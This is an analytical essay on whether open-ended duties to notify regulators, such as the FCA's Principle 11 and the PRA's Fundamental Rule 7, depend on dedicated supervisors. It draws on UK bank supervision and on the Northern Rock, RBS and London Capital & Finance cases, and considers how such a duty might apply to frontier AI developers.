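# Does an open-ended duty to inform a regulator need a standing supervisory relationship? UK banking and frontier AI

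## The duty to tell a regulator, and why it may need a standing relationship

Two public bodies regulate financial firms in the United Kingdom, and large banks answer to both. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms, from high-street banks to small advisers, treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of a narrower group of firms (banks, insurers and major investment firms).

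The FCA and the PRA each have a short set of high-level rules above their detailed ones, and each set includes a duty to keep the regulator informed. Principle 11, one of twelve in the FCA's *PRIN 2.1 The Principles*, requires a firm to be "open and cooperative" with its regulators and to tell the FCA anything about itself "of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". Fundamental Rule 7, one of eight in the PRA's *Fundamental Rules*, has applied since June 2014 and uses almost the same words to require disclosure of "anything relating to the firm of which the PRA would reasonably expect notice". The Bank of England describes the eight rules as an expression of the PRA's general objective, the safety and soundness of firms. Both duties also cover a firm's unregulated activities and other companies in its group, and the PRA's applies wherever in the world the firm operates.

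Open-ended duties to inform a regulator appeal to those regulating fast-changing industries because nobody has to foresee which events will matter. They are therefore tempting to apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. But one argument is that such a duty works for large banks only because officials who know each bank have already told it what they want to hear about. If so, a government that copied the wording without having such officials would learn very little.

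### An open-ended duty beside a list of events

Most reporting rules specify which events a firm must report, so a compliance officer can use them as a checklist. Under the PRA's notification rules, for example, a firm must tell the PRA immediately if someone calls a meeting to consider winding the firm up or if the firm faces prosecution for fraud, and must give it reasonable advance notice of a new head-office telephone number.

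California has taken this route for AI. Its 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, the paper cited here, also proposes a list of questions that developers should answer about the models they use in-house, such as what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

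The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because lists also contain vague terms. For example, a bank must report any matter that could have a "significant" adverse effect on its reputation, and someone has to decide what is significant. The proposal by Charnock and colleagues has the same problem. It calls for a fresh report every 90 days or whenever a developer's use of its internal models changes significantly, whichever comes sooner, but leaves concrete triggers for "significant change" to future work.

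Published guidance makes the open-ended duty more specific. In its chapter on notifications, the FCA gives examples of what Principle 11 covers, but warns that their purpose is "not to give comprehensive advice". Since 1 June 2026, some of the examples have included numerical thresholds. A firm should give notice of circumstances that it thinks may harm at least 40% of a product's customers, cost the firm £10 million in redress (or half its annual revenue from the product), or cause two or more consumers to lose over £10,000 each. The PRA has turned much of the older part of this guidance into binding rules, so a bank must report a major restructuring or a serious failure of its controls whatever it thinks Fundamental Rule 7 requires.

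The open-ended duty therefore adds to the lists by covering whatever they miss. It also affects the reports firms make under the lists, because the FCA requires firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information they give it is complete. The FCA counts information as complete only if it includes anything the FCA would reasonably expect to be there.

A firm that fails to tell the regulator something it should have disclosed risks a fine with no upper limit. The FCA states that a breach of Principle 11 is not a criminal offence, though knowingly or recklessly giving the regulator false or misleading information is.

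### The argument, step by step

1. What a firm must disclose under the open-ended duty depends on what its regulator would reasonably expect to hear.
2. A firm can know what its regulator expects only if someone at the regulator has told it.
3. Dedicated supervisors do the telling, in regular meetings and in letters about that particular firm.
4. So without dedicated supervisors, firms do not know what the duty asks of them, and it does not work.

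This section uses "supervision" as Peter Wills defines it in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. His definition has two elements, which he traces to the oversight of banks. Officials can obtain non-public information outside a formal investigation, by reading internal documents or interviewing staff, and they have discretion over how to respond, from raising a concern privately to delaying a product launch. A dedicated supervisor is an official or team that the regulator assigns to one or very few firms for a long time.

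The first step follows directly from the wording of the two duties. The third is a factual point about how regulators treat large banks. For example, the PRA writes to a large bank's board after each Periodic Summary Meeting, its internal review of the firm.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is too strong as it stands. The test is what the regulator would *reasonably* expect, and a sensible firm can work out much of that from the published examples, the regulator's stated aims and the fines other firms have paid, or by hiring lawyers. But it cannot learn from any of these what particularly concerns the officials who supervise it. They might be uneasy this year about a bank's lending to property developers, for example, and want to hear about a deterioration that they would ignore elsewhere.

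Contact with a supervisor partly creates the duty as well as explaining it, because it changes what the supervisor can reasonably expect to be told. The argument tends to treat these two effects as one. If an official asked last month about a bank's reliance on one large depositor, and the bank said that all was well, the official can reasonably expect a call when the depositor leaves. If the official had never asked, the bank might have had no duty to report the departure.

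The rulebooks presuppose some sort of relationship. A firm that reports orally should speak to its "usual supervisory contact", and the FCA warns that a message left with someone else or on voicemail probably won't count. It also expects firms to raise relevant matters early, before making internal or external commitments. The FCA prefers to get information through an "open and cooperative relationship" and uses its statutory powers when that fails. But firms can share a usual contact, and these provisions don't promise each firm its own official.

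### Who makes the argument

Nobody in the most relevant literature argues in exactly these terms that an open-ended duty to inform a regulator needs a standing supervisory relationship. The closest published statements are about supervision or broad legal principles in general, so applying them to Principle 11 and Fundamental Rule 7 is an inference.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this argument about disclosure. It recommends that governments begin with high-level principles for frontier AI, partly because the risks are poorly understood, and it concedes that principles give companies less certainty than specific rules. It pairs the principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties, partly because developers' incentives differ from the public interest. But the officials in this scheme monitor how developers comply, whereas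 the argument about disclosure requires officials who explain the duty to them.

Michael Bennett's essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* comes closer to describing the mechanism. Bennett argues that teams assigned to one company build relationships through which informal information flows, sometimes before a problem appears in any official report, and that both sides behave better when they know they will meet again. Wills also expects companies to be forthcoming, because candour can earn them lighter treatment. These are reasons a firm might want to talk to its regulator, but a willing firm may still not know what the regulator wants to be told.

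Wills also lists a drawback of supervision: "it may not always be obvious how to comply", because officials with discretion are hard to predict. The disclosure argument, by contrast, treats supervisors as a way to resolve uncertainty. Both can be true, since the same official can make clear what to report but leave firms unsure what will happen after they report it.

The best evidence that the uncertainty is real comes from practitioners. *Regulatory notifications*, guidance from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, states that whether the duty applies to a given matter is "a matter of judgement" for the firm or individual concerned. *Self-reporting obligations for regulated financial services firms*, a note from the law firm Mills & Reeve, uses the word "minefield", because firms want to avoid starting a fuss over something that turns out to be nothing, but also want to avoid a penalty for keeping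 quiet.

### An invented example

A small calculation shows how that dilemma works and how information from a supervisor could change it. The firm and all the numbers are invented.

Suppose a firm considers only its own costs. It reports a matter when

q × d × F > c

where q is the chance that the regulator expects notice of the matter, d is the chance that the regulator discovers the firm's silence, F is the cost to the firm of being caught, and c is the cost of reporting, including the awkward questions that may follow. Let F be 100 and c be 5.

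A firm that has no idea what its regulator cares about might put q at 0.3 for every matter. If d is 0.1, the left-hand side is 3, which is less than 5, so the firm reports nothing, however serious. If d is 0.4, the left-hand side is 12, so the firm reports everything and the regulator has to find the serious matter among many trivial ones. Heavier fines don't solve this, because they raise the left-hand side equally for every matter. If F rises to 400 and d stays at 0.1, the left-hand side is again 12 and the firm reports everything.

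Suppose the firm can now talk to a supervisor, and this moves q to 0.9 for a serious matter and 0.02 for a trivial one. If the chance of discovery, d, is 0.4, the products are 36 and 0.8, and the firm reports only the serious matter. If d is 0.1, the products are 9 and 0.2, and it still reports only the serious matter. This better-informed firm hides the serious matter only if d falls below about 0.056.

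The argument is attractive but loose, because the formula has no term for a supervisor. Anything that separates the two values of q would have the same effect, and for the matters it covers, the FCA's £10 million threshold may separate them as well as a conversation could. A supervisor might also change the other terms. Officials who can read a firm's papers are more likely to discover that it has failed to report something, which raises d. A scheduled meeting makes it easier to mention a problem, which lowers c, and Simmons & Simmons advise firms to use such meetings for this. If a closely supervised bank reported more, an outsider could not easily tell whether it understood its regulator better or expected to be caught.

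Contact can also move q in the wrong direction. A firm whose supervisor has never mentioned some risk may take the silence for a lack of interest and give a serious matter a q of 0.02. This seems the most awkward point for the argument, because an open-ended duty exists largely for matters that nobody foresaw, which past meetings are least likely to have covered.

### Three meanings of "precondition"

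Calling the relationship a precondition of the duty could mean three things, each with different advice for a government that has no AI supervisors. If the duty fails without the relationship, the government should not impose an open-ended duty yet. If punishing silence is unfair without the relationship, it could impose the duty but hold back the penalties. If the duty merely works better with the relationship, it could impose the duty now and hire supervisors as money allows.

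If the duty fails without a relationship, we would expect firms that have no supervisor of their own to report little of value beyond the listed matters, or to send the regulator too much trivia. Evidence that such firms regularly reported serious, unlisted matters would count heavily against the claim, but a fine for failing to notify would not. In June 2026, the New Law Journal reported, the FCA fined Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of BancTrust, close to £100,000 in a case about a failure to notify. The fine is good evidence that the regulator punishes silence but weak evidence that the duty produces disclosure, because such fines come only after someone has failed to disclose. Finding a closely supervised bank that hid its losses would not refute the claim either, because the claim is that a relationship is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

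Unfairness is a moral claim, and evidence can test only its factual part, which is whether the firm could have known what to report. It would count against the claim if the people whom regulators punish mostly knew they had something to report, or had ignored a published example that fitted their case. Simmons & Simmons cite the FCA's action against Santander UK in December 2018 as a warning about selective disclosure, and a firm that discloses selectively has usually noticed that there is something to disclose. The complaint is also weaker from a rich company than from a small one. Schuett and colleagues explicitly assume that frontier AI developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and if they are right, those developers can hardly complain that nobody explained the rule to them.

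The claim that the duty works better with a standing relationship is plausible, but individual cases are a poor test of it. One scandal at a closely supervised bank, or one timely confession, is almost no evidence either way. A comparison of similar firms under closer and looser supervision would count against the claim if the closely supervised firms told their regulator no more, and no sooner, than the others. Closeness might even make things worse through regulatory capture, the tendency of officials to serve the interests of the firms they oversee. Bennett, who favours dedicated supervision, accepts that it aggravates this problem. An official who has come to see things as the bank does may expect to be told less, and under a duty defined by what the regulator would expect, the bank could then argue that it had less to disclose.

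## Large UK banks: how supervisors show a firm what to report

If supervisors tell a large bank what to disclose, we should be able to observe them doing it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) describes its supervisory routine in its published approach to banking supervision, which covers firms ranging from international banking groups to credit unions. This is the regulator's own account of its intentions, so it is better evidence of how supervision is designed than of how supervisors and bankers behave.

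### Who supervises a large bank, and what they see

The PRA sorts banks into four categories by how much they could disrupt the UK financial system if they failed or operated unsafely. The categories run from Category 1, for banks that could cause very significant disruption, to Category 4, for those that could cause almost none on their own. Supervisors get a provisional category from a score based on the firm's regulatory returns, then adjust it using what else they know. They reassess the category every year and tell the firm the result, which gives it a rough idea of how much contact to expect.

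A large bank knows its supervisors by name. Charlotte Gerken and Laura Wallis run the part of the PRA that supervises UK banks and building societies, and they write to all the chief executives each January. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, Gerken and Wallis (2026) could simply refer to "your supervisor" when telling them who would be in touch about the timing of the next review. Risk specialists and other technical staff help the supervisors with particular assessments. The Prudential Regulation Committee, chaired by the Governor of the Bank of England, makes the most important decisions about the largest banks.

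The PRA has few people for all this work. Its latest annual report (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026) recorded a cut of 55 full-time posts, or 4%, in its budgeted headcount. That implies roughly 1,400 posts before the cut, and the people in them also supervise insurers, write rules and vet applications from new firms and senior managers.

The bank's board and individual directors should expect regular conversations with PRA supervisors, and more junior staff attend working meetings. Some discussions are about strategy, while others are for gathering information. The PRA sets no standard number of meetings and calls its approach "not formulaic", because the amount of contact depends on the bank's size, its activities and the risks it poses.

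Supervisors also receive a great deal of information without relying on anyone at the bank to volunteer it. Every bank submits regular data, which the PRA periodically checks through inspections or outside reviewers. Supervisors may examine one area in depth, such as how a trading desk values its positions, by interviewing staff, reading internal documents and running tests. They can also commission a report from a "skilled person", typically a professional services firm, and the PRA now does this more often, especially at the most significant banks. By law, the PRA must meet at least once a year with the external auditors of each bank that matters to financial stability, and it expects auditors to pass on emerging concerns.

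A bank learns from this contact some of what its supervisors want to know. A bank that has to supply extra figures on its largest deposits can infer that the PRA would want to know about a sudden change in them. If inspectors spend a fortnight on one trading desk's valuations, the desk's managers will probably think harder about whether to mention the next valuation dispute.

The same contact also makes the bank more likely to be caught if it keeps quiet, and the PRA's description doesn't show which effect does more to make large banks disclose.

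### The Periodic Summary Meeting and the letter

The Periodic Summary Meeting is an internal review that the bank does not attend. PRA staff discuss the main risks facing the bank, agree a strategy for supervising it and decide what to ask it to do. They also set guidance on how much capital and liquidity (cash and assets it can quickly turn into cash) the bank should hold. Senior officials take part, and people who don't supervise the bank day to day, including risk specialists and independent advisers, challenge the team's assessment. For some banks, the Prudential Regulation Committee may also review it.

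The PRA then writes to the bank. Most firms receive a tailored letter that outlines "the risks that are of greatest concern" and the action the PRA requires. The lowest-impact firms usually receive a standard letter for their peer group.

In response, the bank must make a named senior manager responsible for each main risk and action, and record this in that manager's formal statement of responsibilities. The PRA tells the board when and how it will check that the work is complete. It may also discuss with the bank how success or failure will affect the responsible manager's pay.

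The letter is the clearest way supervision makes an open-ended disclosure duty specific. A manager who learns something awkward can ask whether it bears on the item next to their own name, and getting that wrong could cost them money. Without the letter, they would have to ask whether the PRA would reasonably expect notice of it, which is much harder to answer.

Still, the letter is about risks to manage and problems to fix. The PRA doesn't present it as a list of matters the bank must report, so the bank has to infer that it should tell the PRA if a fix goes wrong. That will usually be easy, but the letter helps much less with a problem unrelated to anything in it.

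Even a close relationship with its supervisors does not give a bank a full account of what they expect. The PRA places every bank in one of five stages according to how close it thinks the bank is to failure, but it doesn't routinely tell the bank its stage, partly because disclosure could cause panic in times of stress. A bank whose supervisors have privately become worried may therefore owe them more information than it realises. The bank may get some indication of their concern, since at the second stage supervision intensifies and the PRA may set additional reporting requirements.

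### The same error at two banks

An invented example illustrates the effect of a firm-specific expectation. Alder Bank and Birch Bank each hold £30 billion of liquid assets, which they could quickly turn into cash. Each uses its own model to estimate that £20 billion would flow out during 30 days of severe stress. Each bank's liquid assets are therefore 150% of its estimated outflow, above the regulatory minimum of 100%.

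Each bank then discovers that for three weeks its model has counted some large company deposits as household savings, which are less likely to be withdrawn in a crisis. The correct outflow is £20.8 billion, so the true cover is 30/20.8, or about 144%. Both banks correct the error before sending the PRA any return that includes the wrong figure.

The PRA's last letter to Alder was about lending against offices and shops. Alder's treasurer recorded the error and fixed it without reporting it, and a supervisor would have little reason to complain. In its last letter to Birch, the PRA named unreliable liquidity data as a major concern and asked for independent checks on the model. Birch's finance director took responsibility for the work and told the PRA in July that the checks were running. In September those checks missed the error for three weeks.

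The error is routine at Alder but notifiable at Birch, even though the missing £0.8 billion matters no more there. Birch has told its supervisors that it has solved a problem, and they would reasonably expect to hear about evidence that it hasn't.

The letter makes a difference only when an error is neither very large nor trivial. If the error had concealed an outflow of more than £30 billion, cover would have been below the minimum and both banks would have had to report it. Even Birch could probably have left an error that changed the ratio by a hundredth of a percentage point for the next scheduled meeting.

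General guidance wouldn't distinguish between the two banks. In a January 2026 letter to all the banks, Gerken and Wallis said that poor data undermines regulatory calculations and that they expected accurate submissions. If that alone made Alder's error notifiable, every bank would have to report every data slip, and the PRA would receive more reports than it could handle. Gerken and Wallis asked chief executives to read the general letter alongside the one about their own firm, which suggests that they don't expect the general letter alone to show a firm what to report. A published numerical threshold wouldn't distinguish between the banks either, because the error is the same size at both.

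This is close to the strongest case for dedicated supervisors, since only something specific to Birch can make its error notifiable. But an inspector who visited once, found the bad data and wrote a clear letter could also have established what the PRA expected of Birch. The advantage of a standing relationship is that someone remembers in September what Birch promised in July and keeps the PRA's expectations up to date.

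### From a one-year to a two-year cycle

The PRA has begun to hold Periodic Summary Meetings less often. In January 2026 the Bank of England announced that larger firms would start moving from an annual meeting to one every two years from 1 March. Some firms had moved in earlier years, and the PRA now intends to move all those still on an annual cycle.

Gerken and Wallis said the longer cycle had proved effective for the firms already on it, because supervisors' plans often run for more than a year. They expected fewer meetings to give supervisors and banks more time to find and fix the main risks. They also wanted to reduce the burden on firms, in line with the PRA's secondary objective of supporting the UK's competitiveness and growth. Sam Woods, then the PRA's chief executive, added that the change would make the PRA's own operations more efficient. The PRA had also just lost 55 posts,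 which gave it an interest in holding fewer meetings, though Gerken and Wallis didn't cite this.

Much of the supervisory relationship should survive. The Bank of England promised to continue regular discussions of important matters and to hold extra meetings when needed. Banks will still submit data and host inspections, and the announcement does not release senior managers from the actions in the last letter. If the relationship consists mainly of people who know each other and talk often, changing the timetable for an internal review might barely affect it.

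The written expectations will get older, though. If letters are evenly spaced, a bank's latest letter is six months old on average under an annual cycle and twelve months old under a two-year cycle. If Birch's data problems had come to light three months after its last review, the next formal letter could have been 21 months away. Its supervisors could have raised their concern in a meeting or an ordinary letter, and the bank would have had to take it just as seriously. But a remark in a meeting is easier to forget or dispute than a letter that went to the whole board.

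The bigger loss may be the PRA's. At the Periodic Summary Meeting, people from outside the supervisory team test its judgement of the bank. If the team has missed something, or has started to see things as the bank does, its colleagues may now take up to twice as long to notice at a scheduled review. Frequent friendly contact with the bank doesn't replace that challenge and, if anything, makes it more necessary.

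The change clearly weakens one formal part of the relationship, and whether it weakens the rest depends on what supervisors do between reviews. The claim that the longer cycle has already worked is hard to assess, because Gerken and Wallis gave no figures and the firms that moved earlier seem to have been mostly smaller ones. It would be reassuring if supervisors wrote to banks as soon as supervisors' expectations changed, and worrying if the number of ordinary meetings also fell.

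### Confidentiality and the cost of candour

A bank may know exactly what to report and still withhold it for fear that the information will spread. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 addresses much of this fear by prohibiting the regulators, and anyone who obtains the information through them, from disclosing confidential information about a firm without the consent of whoever supplied it and whoever it concerns. Breaking the prohibition is a criminal offence. Some exceptions allow regulators to share information with other public authorities, and the prohibition doesn't cover information that is already public.

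Secrecy matters especially to banks because a bank can fail when enough people believe it will. In September 2007 savers queued to withdraw their money from the mortgage lender Northern Rock after news broke that the Bank of England was arranging emergency support for it. When the PRA imposes a requirement on a bank on its own initiative, it normally has to publish information about the requirement, but it can withhold it if publicity would be unfair or would endanger the bank's soundness.

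The invented calculation in the previous section illustrates the effect on candour. In it, a firm that understood its regulator put the expected cost of hiding a serious matter at 36 and the cost of reporting it at 5, so it reported the matter.

Now suppose publicity would cost the bank 100 and half of all reports to the regulator leak. The cost of reporting, c, is then the original 5 for awkward questions plus an expected 50 for publicity, or 55. The bank stays silent even though it knows what its supervisors expect. If a confidentiality law reduces the chance of a leak to 1 in 100, c falls to 6 and the bank reports.

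With these numbers, a clear expectation has no effect until confidentiality makes it worthwhile for a firm to meet it. But confidentiality doesn't depend on dedicated supervisors. Section 348 also protects what a small firm tells a regulator it has never met, so a legislature could provide confidentiality before the regulator had hired any supervisors.

Confidentiality also does not protect a bank from its own supervisor, who may respond to a disclosure by demanding more capital or referring the matter for enforcement. The PRA asks firms to raise possible concerns early and undertakes to "respond proportionately", but it does not promise immunity. A bank's willingness to talk therefore depends partly on how its supervisors reacted last time, which it can learn through a long relationship with them.

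The same secrecy makes the arrangement hard to evaluate. Outsiders can't read the letters that follow Periodic Summary Meetings, or count how often banks volunteer bad news and how often supervisors find it themselves. The most detailed public evidence tends to appear after something has gone wrong.

### Northern Rock: a relationship on paper

By 2007 Northern Rock was the UK's fifth-largest mortgage provider, with more than £100 billion of assets, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). Savers' deposits could not fund its rapid growth, so the bank borrowed from other financial institutions and sold on the mortgages it had made. It lost access to both sources of money in August 2007, and the government nationalised it in February 2008. Its regulator was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the PRA and the FCA have since replaced. In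 March 2008 the FSA published a summary of an internal audit of how it had supervised the bank from January 2005 to August 2007.

Northern Rock had something close to dedicated supervisors on paper. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reports some continuity in the manager and lead associate who handled the bank. For about eight months from June 2006, the team responsible for the bank supervised only one other firm, so the arrangement would have looked rather good in those months if judged by the number of firms per team.

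The supervisors had very little contact with Northern Rock. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reported that they held eight "close and continuous" meetings with the bank in the 31 months under review, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two of the eight were telephone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings in the part of 2007 when Northern Rock had seven.

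The FSA also kept no formal records of key meetings, although its standard practice required them. Three successive heads of department were responsible for Northern Rock, and none of them met its senior management during the period. Until February 2007, the bank was supervised by teams that dealt mainly with insurers. The auditors explained that "close and continuous" supervision involved regularly reassessing the firm's risks as new issues arose, which the supervisory team apparently hadn't realised.

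Northern Rock probably couldn't have learnt much from this about what to report. An FSA panel had reviewed the bank in February 2006 and picked out a handful of issues for close attention, including the coming retirement of its finance director, but supervisors didn't pursue the risks it had identified. Moore also reported that Northern Rock was the only "high impact" firm without a risk mitigation programme, probably the closest equivalent at the time to the list of actions in a modern PRA letter. Without records of the meetings, a later official would have struggled to establish what anyone had asked the bank to watch.

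The Northern Rock case shows that assigning officials to a firm does not in itself produce firm-specific expectations, so a government that only created the posts might get very little for its money. The case is much weaker evidence that the disclosure duty fails without a real relationship. Principle 11 applied to Northern Rock throughout, and the audit's main findings don't include a complaint that the bank concealed how it funded itself. Its published accounts showed its dependence on financial markets.

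The auditors mostly blamed the FSA for how it handled information it already had. The FSA's press release, published in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, lists among the main failings that supervisors did not follow up the weakness in the bank's business model as markets changed, and that the FSA did not make proper use of the available information. Better disclosure might have helped slightly, for example if a supervisor had asked the bank to warn the FSA as soon as it had trouble selling its mortgages. But supervisors weren't acting on the information they had, so they might not have acted on a warning either.

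The FSA's board added that even acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. The board had an interest in believing this, but it may well be right. Northern Rock's funding markets closed because of a shock that began elsewhere, and by the summer of 2007 the bank had little time to find other funding.

The February 2006 panel lengthened the gap between Northern Rock's full reviews from two years to three. Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reports that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, later told MPs that the three-year interval was "inadequate". The PRA is now making two years the standard interval between Periodic Summary Meetings for every firm. The FSA's review was a different exercise, and a two-year gap is much less alarming if supervisors meet the bank dozens of times in between. Northern Rock's supervisors had at most four days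 of contact with the bank in 31 months, and even an annual review might not have made up for that.

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) collapsed in October 2008 and needed £45.5 billion from the government. In the foreword to the Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the FSA's chairman wrote that supervisors had carried out the regulator's approach badly at Northern Rock, but that at RBS the approach itself was mostly at fault. Senior FSA managers had deliberately given a low priority to supervising liquidity. Even a bank that met its supervisors every week could therefore have correctly concluded that the FSA had little interest in hearing about liquidity.

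That is a serious problem for a duty defined by what the regulator would reasonably expect, because supervisors who work closely with a firm pass on the regulator's mistakes as readily as its insights. The FSA's managers made their mistakes when politicians were pressing for "light touch" regulation and warning that unnecessary burdens would make UK firms less competitive. The PRA now has much stricter rules on liquidity and ranks competitiveness below the soundness of banks. But it also gives competitiveness as a reason for holding fewer reviews, and if the regulator's priorities drifted again, its supervisors would probably pass the new priorities on to the banks.

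## Smaller UK firms and listed companies: open-ended duties without a named supervisor

Most firms have no named supervisor to tell them the regulator's priorities, yet Principle 11 binds a one-person mortgage broker as much as a global bank. If the duty needs a standing relationship to work, it should have little effect on tens of thousands of firms, unless they can learn what to report in some other way.

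### How the FCA oversees firms without their own supervisors

The FCA regulates the conduct of around 35,500 firms, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026). Very few have their own supervisory team. In *Modernising our supervisory model* (2025), a letter to chief executives, FCA deputy chief executive Sarah Pritchard put the number under close, continuous supervision at 60 to 70, or roughly one firm in 550. Assigning one official to each firm would require more than six times the FCA's workforce, which Pritchard put at about 5,500 in *Showing our workings* (2026).

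Some of the other firms used to have a named supervisor. Reichman reported in *FCA cuts back direct firm control in supervision overhaul* that the FCA divided firms into a "fixed portfolio", whose members kept their supervisors, and a "flexible portfolio", which it would supervise mainly by reacting to events and studying problems common to many firms. The FCA now calls the first group dedicated firms and the second portfolio firms.

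Under the FCA's *Our approach to supervision* (2024), officials group portfolio firms by business model. They look for trouble in firms' regular returns, consumers' complaints, tips from whistleblowers and calls to the FCA's contact centre. Automation has cut the time they spend on a simple case from up to four hours to about six minutes. Pritchard said the FCA had itself identified nearly 40% of its supervisory caseload from data, intelligence and contact with firms, up from 28% a year earlier. She didn't say how many of the other cases began with a firm volunteering bad news, which would be the most useful figure here.

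The FCA has also changed how it tells these firms about its concerns. It used to write a letter to each group of similar firms, but has now replaced 43 such letters with nine annual reports, one for each sector. Each report covers nearly 4,000 firms on average. The law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA launches new regulatory priorities reports* explains that each firm must work out for itself which priorities apply to its business.

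The gap in supervision between the largest firms and the rest is narrowing. In her letter, Pritchard promised that more firms would have a dedicated contact, starting in 2026, and the FCA has since reported more direct relationships in retail banking and wholesale markets. A contact makes it easier for a firm to ask whether the FCA wants to hear about something, though the contact may know little about the firm. For the largest firms, the FCA is replacing its "always on" programme of supervision with work that it adjusts to the risks it sees.

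### Where a small firm learns what to report

The FCA's Handbook has become more useful to small firms since June 2026, because some of its new numerical thresholds scale with the size of the business and firms can apply them without speaking to an official. Suppose an adviser has 50 clients and earns £300,000 a year from pension advice. The £10 million redress threshold is irrelevant to the adviser, but the alternative threshold, half the annual revenue from the product, is £150,000. The adviser should also report a problem that may harm 20 clients, or cost two of them more than £10,000 each.

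Other parts of the guidance still require firms to use judgement. For example, the FCA expects a firm to notify it of a "comparatively high" number of complaints, which it defines as an increase since the firm's last report that the firm believes points to a recurring problem.

Firms can also learn from published enforcement decisions, but there are now fewer of them. The FCA issued 30 final notices, its formal published decisions, in 2025/26, down from 37 the year before. Over the same period, the number of fines on firms fell from 16 to seven, according to the law firm Linklaters. The FCA has also withdrawn 80% of its older reviews of particular topics, and *How we communicate with firms* tells firms not to rely on most FCA letters from before April 2022. This should stop firms following outdated advice, but it leaves them with fewer examples.

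Lawyers can interpret what remains, and they have reason to recommend reporting early. A&O Shearman's *New U.K. regulatory landscape* warns that regulators often treat late reporting as an aggravating factor when calculating fines. But a small firm may not be able to afford the advice, and its lawyer can't see what the FCA thinks of the firm.

The FCA says it wants every firm to be able to understand its view of the main risks the firm poses. But *FCA authorisation and beyond*, by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, says that portfolio firms "don't necessarily know how the regulator views them". Most of them therefore lack the firm-specific expectations that a large bank gets from its supervisors.

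The FCA sometimes creates such expectations without a standing relationship. It can require an attestation, in which a named senior person confirms that the firm has done, or will do, a particular thing. An executive who has signed one should have little doubt that the FCA would want to know if it turned out to be wrong. The FCA requested ten attestations in the first three months of 2026, all from portfolio firms, according to its *Number of Attestations requested in 2025/26 Q4*. It also commissioned four skilled person reviews that quarter, all concerning portfolio firms, according to its *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q4*. But these measures reached at most 14 firms in the quarter, or about one in 2,500, and the FCA generally uses them when it already has a concern.

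### The 27 notices of October 2019

In October 2019, the FCA issued 27 companies or individuals with final notices involving a breach of Principle 11. According to the National Law Review's *Openness and co-operation* (2019), most of the companies had committed what looked like minor administrative lapses, particularly consumer credit firms that had failed to submit their regular returns. The penalty could still be severe, because the FCA can cancel a firm's permission to do regulated business.

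The FCA tells firms which returns to file and when. It was using Principle 11, which also requires firms to be cooperative, to deal with firms that hadn't filed their returns as required. That is very different from punishing a firm for failing to guess what its regulator wanted to know.

The chance of discovery probably explains much of this pattern. The FCA can see at once that a return is missing, but it may never learn that a small broker had doubts about a product. In the hypothetical calculation of when a firm reports, d, the chance of discovery, is close to 1 for the missing return and close to 0 for the doubts. A regulator with tens of thousands of firms and few staff will tend to punish the failures to report that it can easily detect.

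The notices therefore suggest that the FCA was using Principle 11 against small firms largely to enforce paperwork. They slightly weaken the complaint that it is unfair to punish firms that have no named supervisor, since most of these firms could have known exactly what they had to report. They provide almost no evidence of whether small firms volunteer serious matters that no rule lists. The notices also cover only one month, and consumer credit firms may not be typical.

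Cases against large firms were different. Over the previous 12 months, only three final notices involving Principle 11 had included a multi-million pound fine. One was against Bank of Scotland, which had failed to tell the regulator immediately when it learnt that an employee might have committed a significant fraud against it. That failure did not fall only under an open-ended duty, because the notification rules specifically list significant suspected frauds.

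### London Capital & Finance: many warnings and no single reader

London Capital & Finance (LCF) raised more than £237 million by selling bonds to 11,625 members of the public, supposedly to lend to businesses. It went into administration in January 2019, and the Treasury ordered an independent investigation of how the FCA had regulated it. The *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* (Gloster, 2020) concluded that bondholders had been entitled to more protection than the FCA gave them.

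LCF was one of about 50,000 consumer credit firms that the FCA took over from another regulator in April 2014. The FCA did not proactively supervise firms like it. LCF used its FCA authorisation to attract investors, but Gloster concluded that the firm's bond business was not a regulated activity.

LCF gave the FCA revealing information about its business. In October 2016 it submitted a business plan showing £0 in revenue from regulated business in 2015 and 2016. The FCA nevertheless granted it wider permissions in June 2017. In September 2018 LCF submitted another plan, which stated that its bonds were bringing in £10 million to £15 million a month.

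It also falsely reassured the FCA. From January 2016, FCA staff who checked advertisements objected several times to those from LCF, and LCF changed the wording each time. For instance, it replaced "Protection 100%" with "Assets secured" and assured the FCA that the new phrase was entirely accurate. In August 2017 it told the FCA that all its promotional material went through a full approval process. Gloster found no sign that anyone at the FCA had checked this claim.

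Outsiders gave the FCA much blunter warnings. One person phoned its contact centre at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018. The caller feared a "pyramid scam" and pointed out that LCF claimed to have lent to 160 companies, while its filed accounts seemed to show loans mainly to one connected company. In January 2017 the FCA received an anonymous letter, addressed to a police detective, alleging that LCF had raised £30 million and "lent" it to companies controlled by the people behind the scheme.

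Different teams at the FCA received these warnings. Contact centre staff passed on only three of the calls. One led the advertising team to write about LCF's website, and supervisors closed the other two without action. Nobody investigated the alleged pyramid scam. The letter reached the FCA's consumer credit supervisors, its intelligence team and the official handling LCF's application for wider permissions. After contact with the police, the FCA closed the matter because it believed the letter was about a different company. The official handling the application told the investigation that fraud allegations were "principally a matter for the police".

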